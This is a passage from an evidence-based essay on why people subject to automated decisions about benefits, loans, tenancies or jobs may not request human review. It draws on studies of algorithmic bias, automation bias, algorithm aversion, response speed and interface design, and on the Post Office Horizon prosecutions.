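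One of the studies suggests that lower outrage might not make people less willing to act. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies to imagine gender discrimination in hiring at their own firm. They, too, were less outraged if an algorithm was responsible than if an employee was. But there was no significant difference in how strongly they felt that the firm should get rid of the algorithm or employee, carry out an audit or apologise publicly. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't refute Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding about willingness to act, but it is evidence against a large effect.

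People also seem to believe that algorithms can be prejudiced. In a study with 783 participants, some read that the algorithm CompNet came from a company run by men and known for hostility to women. They were as outraged at the algorithm (5.83) as others were at a human (5.85). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the company was described as run by women and treating both sexes equally. A rejected applicant might therefore become more suspicious of the software if she knew something bad about its makers, but she often won't know who they are.

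Participants in these studies also had evidence of discrimination. The woman refused by the lender's software has only her own letter, so she has less reason to doubt that machines are impartial. But she can appeal without suspecting bias, as can the tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction. Perceived impartiality seems most likely to deter people whose main ground for complaint would be discrimination.

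### Impartial but unfair

People often don't rate machines' decisions as fairer than humans', though we might expect them to if they think machines are more impartial. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Some participants read that a human would make these decisions alone, and others that a machine would make them and no human could override it. In two other versions, a human made the final decision after receiving an algorithm's assessment. The human always did a separate analysis in one version and usually relied on the algorithm in the other.

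On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the machine alone lowest for fairness, at 4.64, the human alone at 4.89, and the human who always did a separate analysis highest, at 5.20. The differences are small, and all the averages were on the fair side of the scale. Participants thought the machine would be about as accurate as the human, so fear of mistakes doesn't seem to explain its lower rating. They may have disliked the machine itself or the absence of anyone who could overrule it. The experiment varied both together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

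The human who usually relied on the algorithm scored 4.84, which was not significantly different from the score for the human alone. This is a little worrying for human fallback because it suggests that people may be satisfied to know that a human is in charge, even if that human seldom looks at a case.

Other researchers have found preferences in both directions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe work by Chen and colleagues, whose participants considered a human judge fairer than an algorithmic one. They also describe work by Marcinkowski and colleagues, whose student participants considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks and algorithms were fairer for simple ones.

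Impartiality is only one part of fairness, which makes these results easier to reconcile. Psychologists who study fair procedures also consider whether a decision rests on accurate information and whether someone can correct it. People may also want the decision-maker to treat them with respect. Someone could therefore believe that a machine is impartial and still think it is an unfair way to make a decision about her.

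The belief that algorithms ignore individual differences may lead some people to prefer a machine and others to prefer a human. It reassures someone who fears that a human would hold her background against her. But someone with an unusual case may worry that the machine will miss what makes it unusual. Chugunova and Luhan cite research by Newman and colleagues in which people thought AI decisions about promotion and performance were reductionist. A worker who took a year off to look after a sick parent might want a human to judge her record because she thinks the machine would treat her like everyone else.

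### Group membership and experience of discrimination

People who have faced prejudice from humans have more reason to prefer a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention an experiment by Miller and Keiser that fits this idea. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police.

But people from these groups may also be more suspicious of algorithms. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 45 per cent of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25 per cent of White respondents. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61 and 49 per cent. A person who considers a machine unfair could still choose the camera if they thought the available human would be worse.

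In Bigman and colleagues' large British sample, men's outrage at discrimination against women was 6.06 when a human was responsible and 5.62 when an algorithm was. Women's outrage was 6.39 and 6.23, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Women, who would be the victims, may therefore have been slower to excuse the algorithm. But Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in an algorithm's decisions, so belonging to the affected group doesn't reliably prevent this mistake.

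Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied how people react when an algorithm discriminates against their own group. They argue that people react worse if the algorithm seems to sort individuals into social categories, as a prejudiced human would. In one experiment, 191 women read about a company whose recruitment algorithm was biased either against women or in their favour. Their attitude to the company averaged 2.53 out of 7 when the bias was against women and 3.55 when it favoured them. Women who read about bias against women were also more likely to think that the algorithm relied on stereotypes, such as that women are emotional. This belief accounted statistically for about a fifth of the difference in attitudes.

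The reason for the discrimination mattered too. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti told 380 African Americans about a car insurer whose algorithm had made a mistake in setting premiums. Among those who read that it had disadvantaged Black customers, attitudes to the insurer averaged 1.81 if they were told the algorithm had used a proxy for race (a feature that tends to correlate with race, as postcode can) and 2.34 if they were given no such explanation. In a similar experiment, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain's face recognition system. Those who read that it had failed Black doctors were less willing to recommend the hospitals if they were told the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.24 against 4.04).

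A different explanation had the opposite effect. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti told 422 women about a university whose algorithm had made a mistake in offering online courses to female students. When the mistake had disadvantaged women, participants' attitudes were less negative if the algorithm had followed a statistical rule (4.66 against 4.11). Such a rule uses facts about a group, for example that women on average take more leave to care for relatives.

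Learning about a proxy made people angrier, and learning about a statistical rule made them more forgiving. These reactions don't follow from the idea that a fair machine ignores who people are, because an algorithm that uses postcodes may have no information about race, while one that uses facts about women as a group openly takes sex into account. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti suggest that statistics seem objective, whereas people know proxies from everyday prejudice, such as taking a foreign accent for a sign of low intelligence. If they are right, a company could make a discriminatory decision look acceptable by describing it as statistical.

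Sarial-Abi and Giannetti didn't include a human decision-maker for comparison. Their participants might have been even angrier at a prejudiced manager, so the results are compatible with those of Bonezzi and Ostinelli. But the results show that people can recognise bias in a machine and hold it against the organisation that uses it.

### From attitudes to appeals

The online experiments on jobs and loans, the Hamburg experiment and the punishment experiment measured which decision-maker people chose, so they provide some evidence about opting out. Of these, only the Hamburg and punishment experiments had money at stake. Research by Bonezzi and Ostinelli, Bigman and colleagues, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, and Sarial-Abi and Giannetti measured attitudes. None of this work tracked whether people appealed against real decisions about themselves.

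Sarial-Abi and Giannetti analysed complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Between 2018 and 2021, older consumers filed 2,244 complaints that mentioned algorithms, software, computers or automation. About 12 per cent of these also contained words related to discrimination or fairness, and their tone was more negative. The difference in tone may mean little, because words such as "unfair" are themselves negative. Still, the complaints were about how financial companies had treated real people, some of whom apparently thought an automated system had been unfair. The database excludes people who received similar decisions, assumed that a computer had no reason to be unfair, and didn't complain.

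## The belief that machines do not make mistakes

Perceived infallibility affects the decision to ask for review more directly than perceived impartiality does, because people who think machines don't make mistakes will underestimate p, the chance that a decision is wrong. Few people say that computers never go wrong, but many expect them to go wrong very rarely. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. The researchers told some students beforehand that they would see a computer program's answers, and told others that they would see a previous participant's. They told both groups that this help wasn't perfect. On average, the students expected the program to make about 14 mistakes in 200 slides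 and the person to make about 46.

The same researchers later called this expectation the "perfect automation schema", where a schema is a ready-made idea of how a kind of thing behaves. The name is slightly exaggerated, since 14 mistakes in 200 isn't perfect, but it reflects the idea that people don't expect to see a machine fail, and that they stop trusting it when they do.

We can apply these expectations to the earlier example of the man whose unemployment payments were cut. He values an afternoon at $60, and reviewers correct four in five wrong decisions. If he expects software to be wrong about 7 per cent of the time, as the students did, he'll appeal against its decision only if the cut is more than about $1,060. If he expects a clerk to be wrong 23 per cent of the time, he'll appeal against a clerk's cuts of more than about $325. He would therefore appeal against a cut between those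 two amounts if a clerk made it, but not if software did.

The students were guessing about a visual task, though, and people may expect less of software that judges benefit claims.

### Why people follow wrong advice

In the early experiments on automation bias, pilots and students often followed a machine that was wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 flight simulator study led by Kathleen Mosier. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, and 75 per cent of them did, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

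The pilots may have believed the checklist over their instruments, or they may not have looked at the instruments. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by making sure people saw both sources. She asked 70 students to imagine that they are flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, and each time Skitka told them how often each source was right.

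Students would have averaged +1 if they had always followed the computer and −1 if they had always followed the gauges. The actual average was 0.01, and most students went with whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students made similar choices about a car whose on-board computer disagreed with its gauges, and they averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that students in her simulated flying task had followed wrong recommendations mainly because they hadn't checked the gauges, rather than because they had checked them and believed the computer anyway.

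The averages don't show that some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka also gave the students exact reliability figures. A rejected tenant has no such figures and has to guess how reliable the machine is, so a belief that machines are nearly perfect could mislead her.

Other experiments by Skitka and her colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggest that beliefs about computers matter most when contrary information is easy to see. In those cases, students who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. When the information took effort to find, beliefs mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more. An affected person usually has to make an effort to find out whether a decision is wrong, so her opinion of machines may matter less than how much effort that takes.

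Telling people to check doesn't seem to help much. Skitka had 144 students do the flying task alone or in pairs. Those in pairs followed about as many wrong recommendations as those working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.6 wrong recommendations out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the computer hadn't flagged.

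### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an experiment in which people trusted a robot during a simulated emergency. The robot, labelled as an emergency guide, first led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it made obvious navigation mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

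All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

People who had just watched the robot make a mistake probably didn't follow it because they believed it never made mistakes. They may have thought an emergency robot would be better at handling emergencies than at finding meeting rooms. They may also have followed it because it was the only guide available, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have followed a person who had guided them just as badly. The experiment does show that people sometimes keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail.

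### Newer systems

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. In several, wrong advice made experts much less accurate. In a study of 30 doctors reading electrocardiograms, incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 per cent among those training in cardiology, and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others. In another study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

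These drops are large, but they don't show that the doctors thought the machine infallible. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine 95 per cent. If she can't tell which cases the machine gets wrong, she'll do best by following it, though she'll then be wrong whenever it is. An experiment that gives her mostly wrong advice will make this policy look foolish, even though it would serve her well in a hospital.

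Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. This suggests they used the algorithm's advice when it suited their prejudices, and didn't simply defer to it. Romeo and Conti also searched for studies of professionals, so their review is mostly about operators and doesn't show how often affected people accept wrong decisions.

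Romeo and Conti describe work by Duan and colleagues that offers some clues about where beliefs about machines come from. People who had learned to trust one AI system carried that trust over to others, whereas trusting a reliable colleague doesn't usually make us trust a stranger. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, someone whose navigation app has served her well for years might also trust a landlord's screening program, even though the two have nothing in common except that they run on computers.

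Horowitz and Kahn, whose study is also in the review, found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid relying on it, while those with moderate knowledge tended to rely on it too much. Those who knew a lot were the most balanced in how much they relied on it. So a little education about AI won't necessarily make people more willing to question it.

Experiments have also found over-reliance on chatbots based on large language models. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. They did better than they would have by copying every error, but the training hadn't fully protected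 them.

Chatbot answers can include expressions of uncertainty, which most older decision aids didn't provide. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. A rejection letter from a landlord or a benefits agency rarely includes such wording, even if the software's score was close to the cutoff.

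### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without checking the available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

As an example of the weak kind, they describe a simulated prescribing system that gave final-year medical students wrong advice. In simple cases, the advice increased the rate of commission errors by 66 per cent compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

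In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, cited as an example of strong bias, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made a correct assessment wrong in 38 cases, about 7 per cent of all estimates, and improved the estimate in the other 29. The study is weak evidence that pathologists believe machines don't make mistakes, since they usually kept their own assessment, and switching made the estimate worse only slightly more often than it improved it.

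An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which used a game about trust, provides stronger evidence. Players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing how that person had behaved before. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when they received advice to cooperate that they believed came from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when they believed it came from a human expert. Many players deferred to the machine even though they had seen the evidence, formed an opinion and had something to lose.

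Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI system can be biased even when a person is unsure of their own judgement. In their example, a loan officer thinks a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few people whose income varies like this applicant's, but he accepts the rating because the system has usually been right. If the rating is wrong, they argue, his decision was biased because he knew of a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

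Weak automation bias is usually a better description of someone who never asks for review. She assumes the decision is right and doesn't check it. If software sets her benefit payment too low by using last year's rent, for example, she could find the mistake by comparing the letter with her tenancy agreement, but she doesn't bother because she expects the computer to be right.

But Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only when someone could reasonably get the evidence. A loan applicant who can't see her credit file or the lender's model has no evidence to weigh before deciding whether to ask for human review, which may be the only way to find out whether there was a mistake. She may still trust the machine too much, but her mistake is then about how often machines make mistakes in general, not a failure to check.

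If the tenant with someone else's eviction on her file knows about the mistake and doesn't appeal, she probably doubts that anyone will fix it, or has found another flat. It seems unlikely that her bias is strong enough to make her believe the computer over what she knows about her own rental history.

### When people lose faith in algorithms

People can also be too reluctant to rely on machines. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people forecast things such as how well MBA students would do, and could choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele's (2020) review of 118 experimental studies of how people deal with machines, reports that people who had seen the model make mistakes were more likely to rely on themselves, even though the model forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

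Participants in the experiments who hadn't seen the model perform said they were more confident in it than in human forecasts. The same study therefore found both a belief that machines are accurate and the loss of that belief. An experiment in Chugunova and Sele's review supports this account, since bad advice reduced people's use of an automated adviser more than their use of a human one.

Dzindolet and colleagues found something similar among the students who looked for soldiers. In one set of experiments, the program gave its answer only after the students had given their own. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether their own answers or the program's would count. Of those who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own.

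Seeing errors can't be the whole explanation. Chugunova and Sele cite experiments in which people resisted medical AI even after researchers told them it was more accurate than a human, apparently because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them. Some of Dzindolet's students said it seemed fairer for their reward to depend on their own work.

Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks, people who chose between an algorithm and themselves tended to favour themselves, out of overconfidence, while those who chose between an algorithm and another person tended to favour the algorithm. Someone who asks for human review hands her claim to a stranger at the agency, so evidence that people prefer their own judgement to a machine's doesn't imply that they'll prefer a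 clerk's.

### Errors that people notice

Both findings can be true because people learn about only some of a machine's errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the forecasts next to the results. A person affected by an automated decision rarely gets that comparison, so she can believe for years that machines are accurate even while they make mistakes about her.

Whether she notices depends partly on whether the decision went her way. People judge a procedure to be fairer when it gives them what they want, an effect researchers call outcome favourability. In 2020 Wang, Harper and Zhu asked online workers to rate the fairness of an algorithm that would decide whether workers like them got a valuable qualification. People rated it as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups.

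People think less of a system when it refuses them, which is a problem for the idea that trust in machines keeps people from contesting refusals. In experiments published by Yalcin and colleagues in 2022, people were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a human, but reacted to rejections in much the same way whoever had made them. If people thought that machines didn't make mistakes, we might expect a machine's rejection to affect them more than a human's, or at least expect them to see it differently.

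Some evidence points the other way. Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which people considered coercive actions less unjust, and retaliated less, when a computer rather than a person took them. But people appeal to get something back, and they may want that even if they aren't angry.

Outcome favourability has a different implication for mistakes that don't look like refusals. Suppose a woman is entitled to $900 a month in housing benefit. If the software refuses her claim, she loses $10,800 over a year, and she'll notice when the rent is due. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the refusal is wrong, and the reviewer corrects four in five errors, an appeal would seem worth about $2,600 to her, so she'll probably file one even if it takes days.

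Now suppose the software leaves out one of her children and awards her $780 a month. She loses $1,440 over the year, but the letter says her claim has succeeded. If it occurs to her that the amount might be wrong, she may put the chance at 2 per cent. An appeal would then seem worth about $23, too little to justify spending an afternoon on it. Because the award is in fact wrong, an appeal would be worth about $1,150.

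People also overrate software when its mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose an agency's software decides 1,000 claims, wrongly refusing 20 and underpaying another 80, so that 10 per cent of its decisions are wrong. If every wrongly refused claimant finds out, but only one in ten of the underpaid do, the claimants will know of 28 mistakes. Even if they shared what they knew, they would conclude that the software was right about 97 per cent of the time.

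So the belief that machines do not make mistakes is more likely to hurt people who are slightly underpaid than people who get nothing. The underpaid lose smaller sums, but there may be many more of them, and a system that relies on complaints to find its errors will miss their cases.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English law contains a version of this belief. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended dropping this rule, partly because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in the data people entered. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts then relied instead on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it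 wasn't.

Around the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

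One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010, when she was pregnant, a court sentenced her to 15 months in prison for stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records that could have proved it. In theory, defendants could rebut the presumption with evidence of a malfunction, but subpostmasters could see only the totals on their own screens.

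Many subpostmasters never shared the belief. They knew they hadn't taken the money, and they rang the Post Office's helpline and disputed the figures. Some made up the shortfalls from their savings or pleaded guilty to lesser charges, but fear of prison explains this better than faith in Horizon. The people who were supposed to check the computer trusted it too much. In the earlier model, the subpostmasters estimated p roughly correctly, but the institution's belief had pushed r, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, close to zero.

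In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest. The presumption still applied after these changes. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it, including which kinds of computer evidence a new rule should cover. A breathalyser and an accounting system used in thousands of branches both produce such evidence, but a defendant is much less likely to be able to find a fault in the accounting system.

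## Speed and interface design

A system's speed could discourage people from asking for human review by making the system seem more accurate or by making a human seem slow in comparison. These effects can occur separately, since someone can think poorly of an instant decision and still not want to wait three weeks for a better one.

Oesterling and colleagues were concerned with the first effect and cited a 2020 review of trust in AI by Glikson and Woolley for it. But experiments that vary response time have had conflicting results, and in several of them people had a lower opinion of a fast machine.

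### Fast and slow predictions

The best evidence that speed makes machines seem accurate comes from *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), which reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, about 600 people imagined working as university admissions officers or sales officers. They read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction, either quickly ("immediately", for example) or slowly ("after a long pause"). People rated the algorithm's slow predictions as very slightly less accurate than its fast ones, by 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations in the two studies. They rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, by 0.25 and 0.15.

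A third study, with 486 people, looked at why. About four in five participants thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took a slow answer as a sign of effort in both cases, but rated only the human as more accurate for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's accuracy rating rose from 3.34 for fast predictions to 4.85 for slow ones, while the algorithm's fell from 4.91 to 4.69.

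The result for humans also matters for appeals. A clerk who confirms a refusal after ten seconds may look careless, while a three-week review may look thorough even if the file sat unread for most of that time. A long wait could raise people's estimate of r, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, but also discourage them from requesting a review.

In the sixth study, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm's prediction and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after slow predictions and 3.48 after fast ones. Another 50 people, who learned nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. So slow predictions increased people's interest in consulting a colleague, but fast ones didn't noticeably reduce it. The comparison group was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of fast predictions.

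In the last study, participants saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches. Some predictions had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds and others 11 to 13. Participants picked three and earned five pence for each one that came true. Efendić and colleagues had assigned the response times at random, so speed carried no information about accuracy, but 63.5 per cent of the choices were for fast predictions.

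Most participants in these studies could compare several predictions. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw, the algorithm's speed usually made no difference. The exception was a football study, in which the gap between ratings of fast and slow predictions was 0.44 points at the first match and 0.78 by the twelfth. An applicant rejected by a landlord's software typically sees one decision and has no slower one to compare it with. Speed probably has more influence on the letting agent who uses the software every day.

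In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić suggests that managers could adjust a system's response time so that staff trust its predictions more. He reasons that algorithmic predictions tend to be more accurate. But the same adjustment would also increase trust in an inaccurate system, and a firm could make it without telling the people who rely on the results.

### When slower machines seem better

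In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that delay could help people judge an algorithm better. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the advice came more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had reached their estimates.

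A pause helps only if people have information to think about. Park's participants could form their own estimates, as a tenant could if the landlord showed her the file behind a decision. If she sees only the word "rejected", a pause gives her nothing to compare it with.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In two of their studies, with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues described some predictions as very difficult because only one or two useful pieces of information were available. Averaged across human and algorithmic predictions, people rated slow predictions of this kind as more accurate than fast ones. A tenant who thinks screening means looking up records may see nothing odd in a three-second rejection, but if she thinks it means weighing her circumstances, she may suspect that they weren't considered.

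People may see chatbots' work as difficult in this sense. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The chatbot started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated its answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful after 2 seconds than after 9. But the delay had no significant effect on how much they trusted the information or how often they asked the chatbot for something.

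Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking, and 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. This suspicion was most common after the longest waits. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), which studied chatbots that displayed their "thinking", participants also tended to interpret the time as effort, and said this affected their trust and willingness to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

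### Letting people see the work

People may care less about how long a machine takes than about what they see while they wait. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) simulated a flight-search website. Some of their 266 participants got results at once, while others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or one with a running list of the sites being searched. Everyone got the same flights. Participants who saw the list valued the service at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits generally lowered the ratings in both groups.

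Seeing the work seemed to matter more than how much work was done. In another experiment, with 116 people, whether the service searched 3 sites or 36 had no significant effect on how much people valued it.

Buell and Norton found, though, that visible effort could backfire when the result was bad, as it is for a refused applicant. They had 280 people use a simulated dating site that showed each of them one match. The matches had the same written profile and compatibility score, and differed only in whether the photograph was attractive or unattractive. The table gives the average value people placed on the service, out of 7, for each type of photograph.

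| What people saw before the match | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (instant result) | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| Progress bar, 15 seconds | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| Visible search, 15 seconds | 4.06 | 2.47 |
| Progress bar, 30 seconds | 3.11 | 2.58 |
| Visible search, 30 seconds | 3.42 | 2.10 |

If people react to refusals in the same way, showing applicants an animated check of their records may make them angrier when a landlord rejects them. But participants rated the service's value, not its accuracy. An applicant could resent a thorough check that ended in rejection and still think the result was probably right.

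A chatbot's visible work is the answer itself, which usually appears a few words at a time. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured the effect of this gradual display using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the stored one almost instantly.

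Some stored texts appeared gradually at times and all at once at others, so Chen and colleagues could compare votes for identical wording. Excluding ties, these texts won 57 per cent of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage.

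This effect is much larger than those Efendić and colleagues found, and it came from people using a real service. It also goes against the idea that speed makes a machine more convincing. However, the visitors were choosing between two answers, while a person who gets a decision about her benefits has no second decision to compare it with. Since a fast prediction can gain trust while an instant page of text loses it, we can't predict from a general claim about speed whether it will raise or lower trust in a particular rejection.

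### The cost of waiting for a human

The faster the software is, the more time people lose by opting out and choosing a human. If a clerk takes three weeks and the software takes three seconds, choosing the clerk means waiting three weeks longer. If the software also took three weeks, choosing the clerk would add no delay. The delay affects everyone who opts out, including people whom the software would have accepted at once.

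Appeals are different because, once the software has refused someone, the review takes three weeks however long the first decision took. A fast refusal can even help by leaving more time for the review. Suppose a tenant applies on the 1st of the month and has to leave her old flat on the 30th. She has time for a review if software refuses her on the 1st, but not if a clerk refuses her on the 20th.

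People avoid even much shorter waits. Buell and Norton had 118 participants try two travel sites that gave identical results, one instantly and the other after a delay. When the slower site showed only a progress bar, 42 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 23 per cent after a 60-second wait. When it showed the search in progress, 62 per cent preferred it after 30 seconds and 63 per cent after 60. An agency might therefore make the wait for a review more bearable by showing claimants what the reviewer is doing, though some reviews will still end in a second refusal.

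On compar:IA, each doubling of the length of time the first exchange took lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found a similar tendency in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. If a chatbot offers callers or claimants a human only after several exchanges, delays could make some of them leave before the offer.

These waits lasted seconds or minutes, on travel and chat sites where people lost little by leaving. Someone who has lost a month's rent would probably be more patient. But a review that takes weeks gives her more time to miss a deadline or find another solution.

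How often a system makes decisions also affects whether an appeal is worthwhile. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes the duration of an automated judgement from its timing and frequency. Suppose software recalculates a woman's benefit every month and underpays her by $120 each time. She is sure of the mistake, reviewers correct four in five errors, and an appeal takes $60 worth of her time. An appeal that fixes one month is then worth $96 on average, which only just justifies the effort, and she would have to appeal again the next month. If the correction carries over for a year, the same appeal is worth $1,152.

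### The screens between a decision and a person

A person who distrusts an automated decision still has to work out how to request human review. Each design choice in that process can reduce requests without changing anyone's opinion of the machine.

Efendić and colleagues removed most of these obstacles by asking participants how likely they were to consult a colleague. Every participant saw the option in plain words, and none had to fill in a form or wait. A rejected tenant, however, may have to look for the option of human review in a menu or at the bottom of an email.

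The order of the screens can matter as much as the position of the appeal link. The man whose unemployment payments were cut by $1,200 might not think an appeal is worth an afternoon. If the next screen shows that the software counted wages he never earned, the appeal is now worth about $960 to him. But if the link appears only on the first screen, he sees it before he has a reason to use it.

People need to be able to tell from the label what they'll get. "Appeal" might suggest lawyers, and "request reconsideration" leaves it unclear whether a person or the same software will do it. If people assume it's the software, they'll expect r to be close to zero and may reasonably not bother. "Ask a member of staff to check this decision" is longer but makes it clearer who will do the review.

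The default option is the design choice that most affects whether people opt out. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit online, of whom 200 definitely want software to decide, 100 definitely want a clerk, and 700 leave whatever the form preselects. Then 100 people get a clerk if the form preselects the software, and 800 do if it preselects the clerk. An official who saw only the first result might conclude that nine in ten applicants trust the software, when most of them have expressed no view. If the form preselected nothing, the 700 would have to choose, and the agency would learn more about what they want.

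Small losses at each step also add up. Imagine that software wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants, who all know it made a mistake. Seven in ten notice the link to human review, and four in five of those understand the label, which leaves 560. The form has five pages, and one in ten of the remaining people give up on each page, so 331 reach the end. There they read that a review takes up to three weeks, and a quarter of them leave. Only 248 people ask for a review, although none of the 1,000 trusts the decision. With a two-page form, 340 would ask.

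These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the service and the stakes. An agency could measure them by recording how many people reach each page, or by randomly giving some people a shorter form.

The stated wait can also mislead people. Suppose the tenant is staying in a hotel at $70 a night and will have to stay there while she waits for a review. Getting this flat would be worth $1,000 to her, and the reviewer corrects four in five errors, so the review is worth $800. If most reviews take three days, hers would cost $210 in hotel bills and $60 of her time. But if the screen says "up to three weeks" and she plans for all three, she'll expect the review to cost $1,530 and won't ask for one.

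### Human-like chatbots

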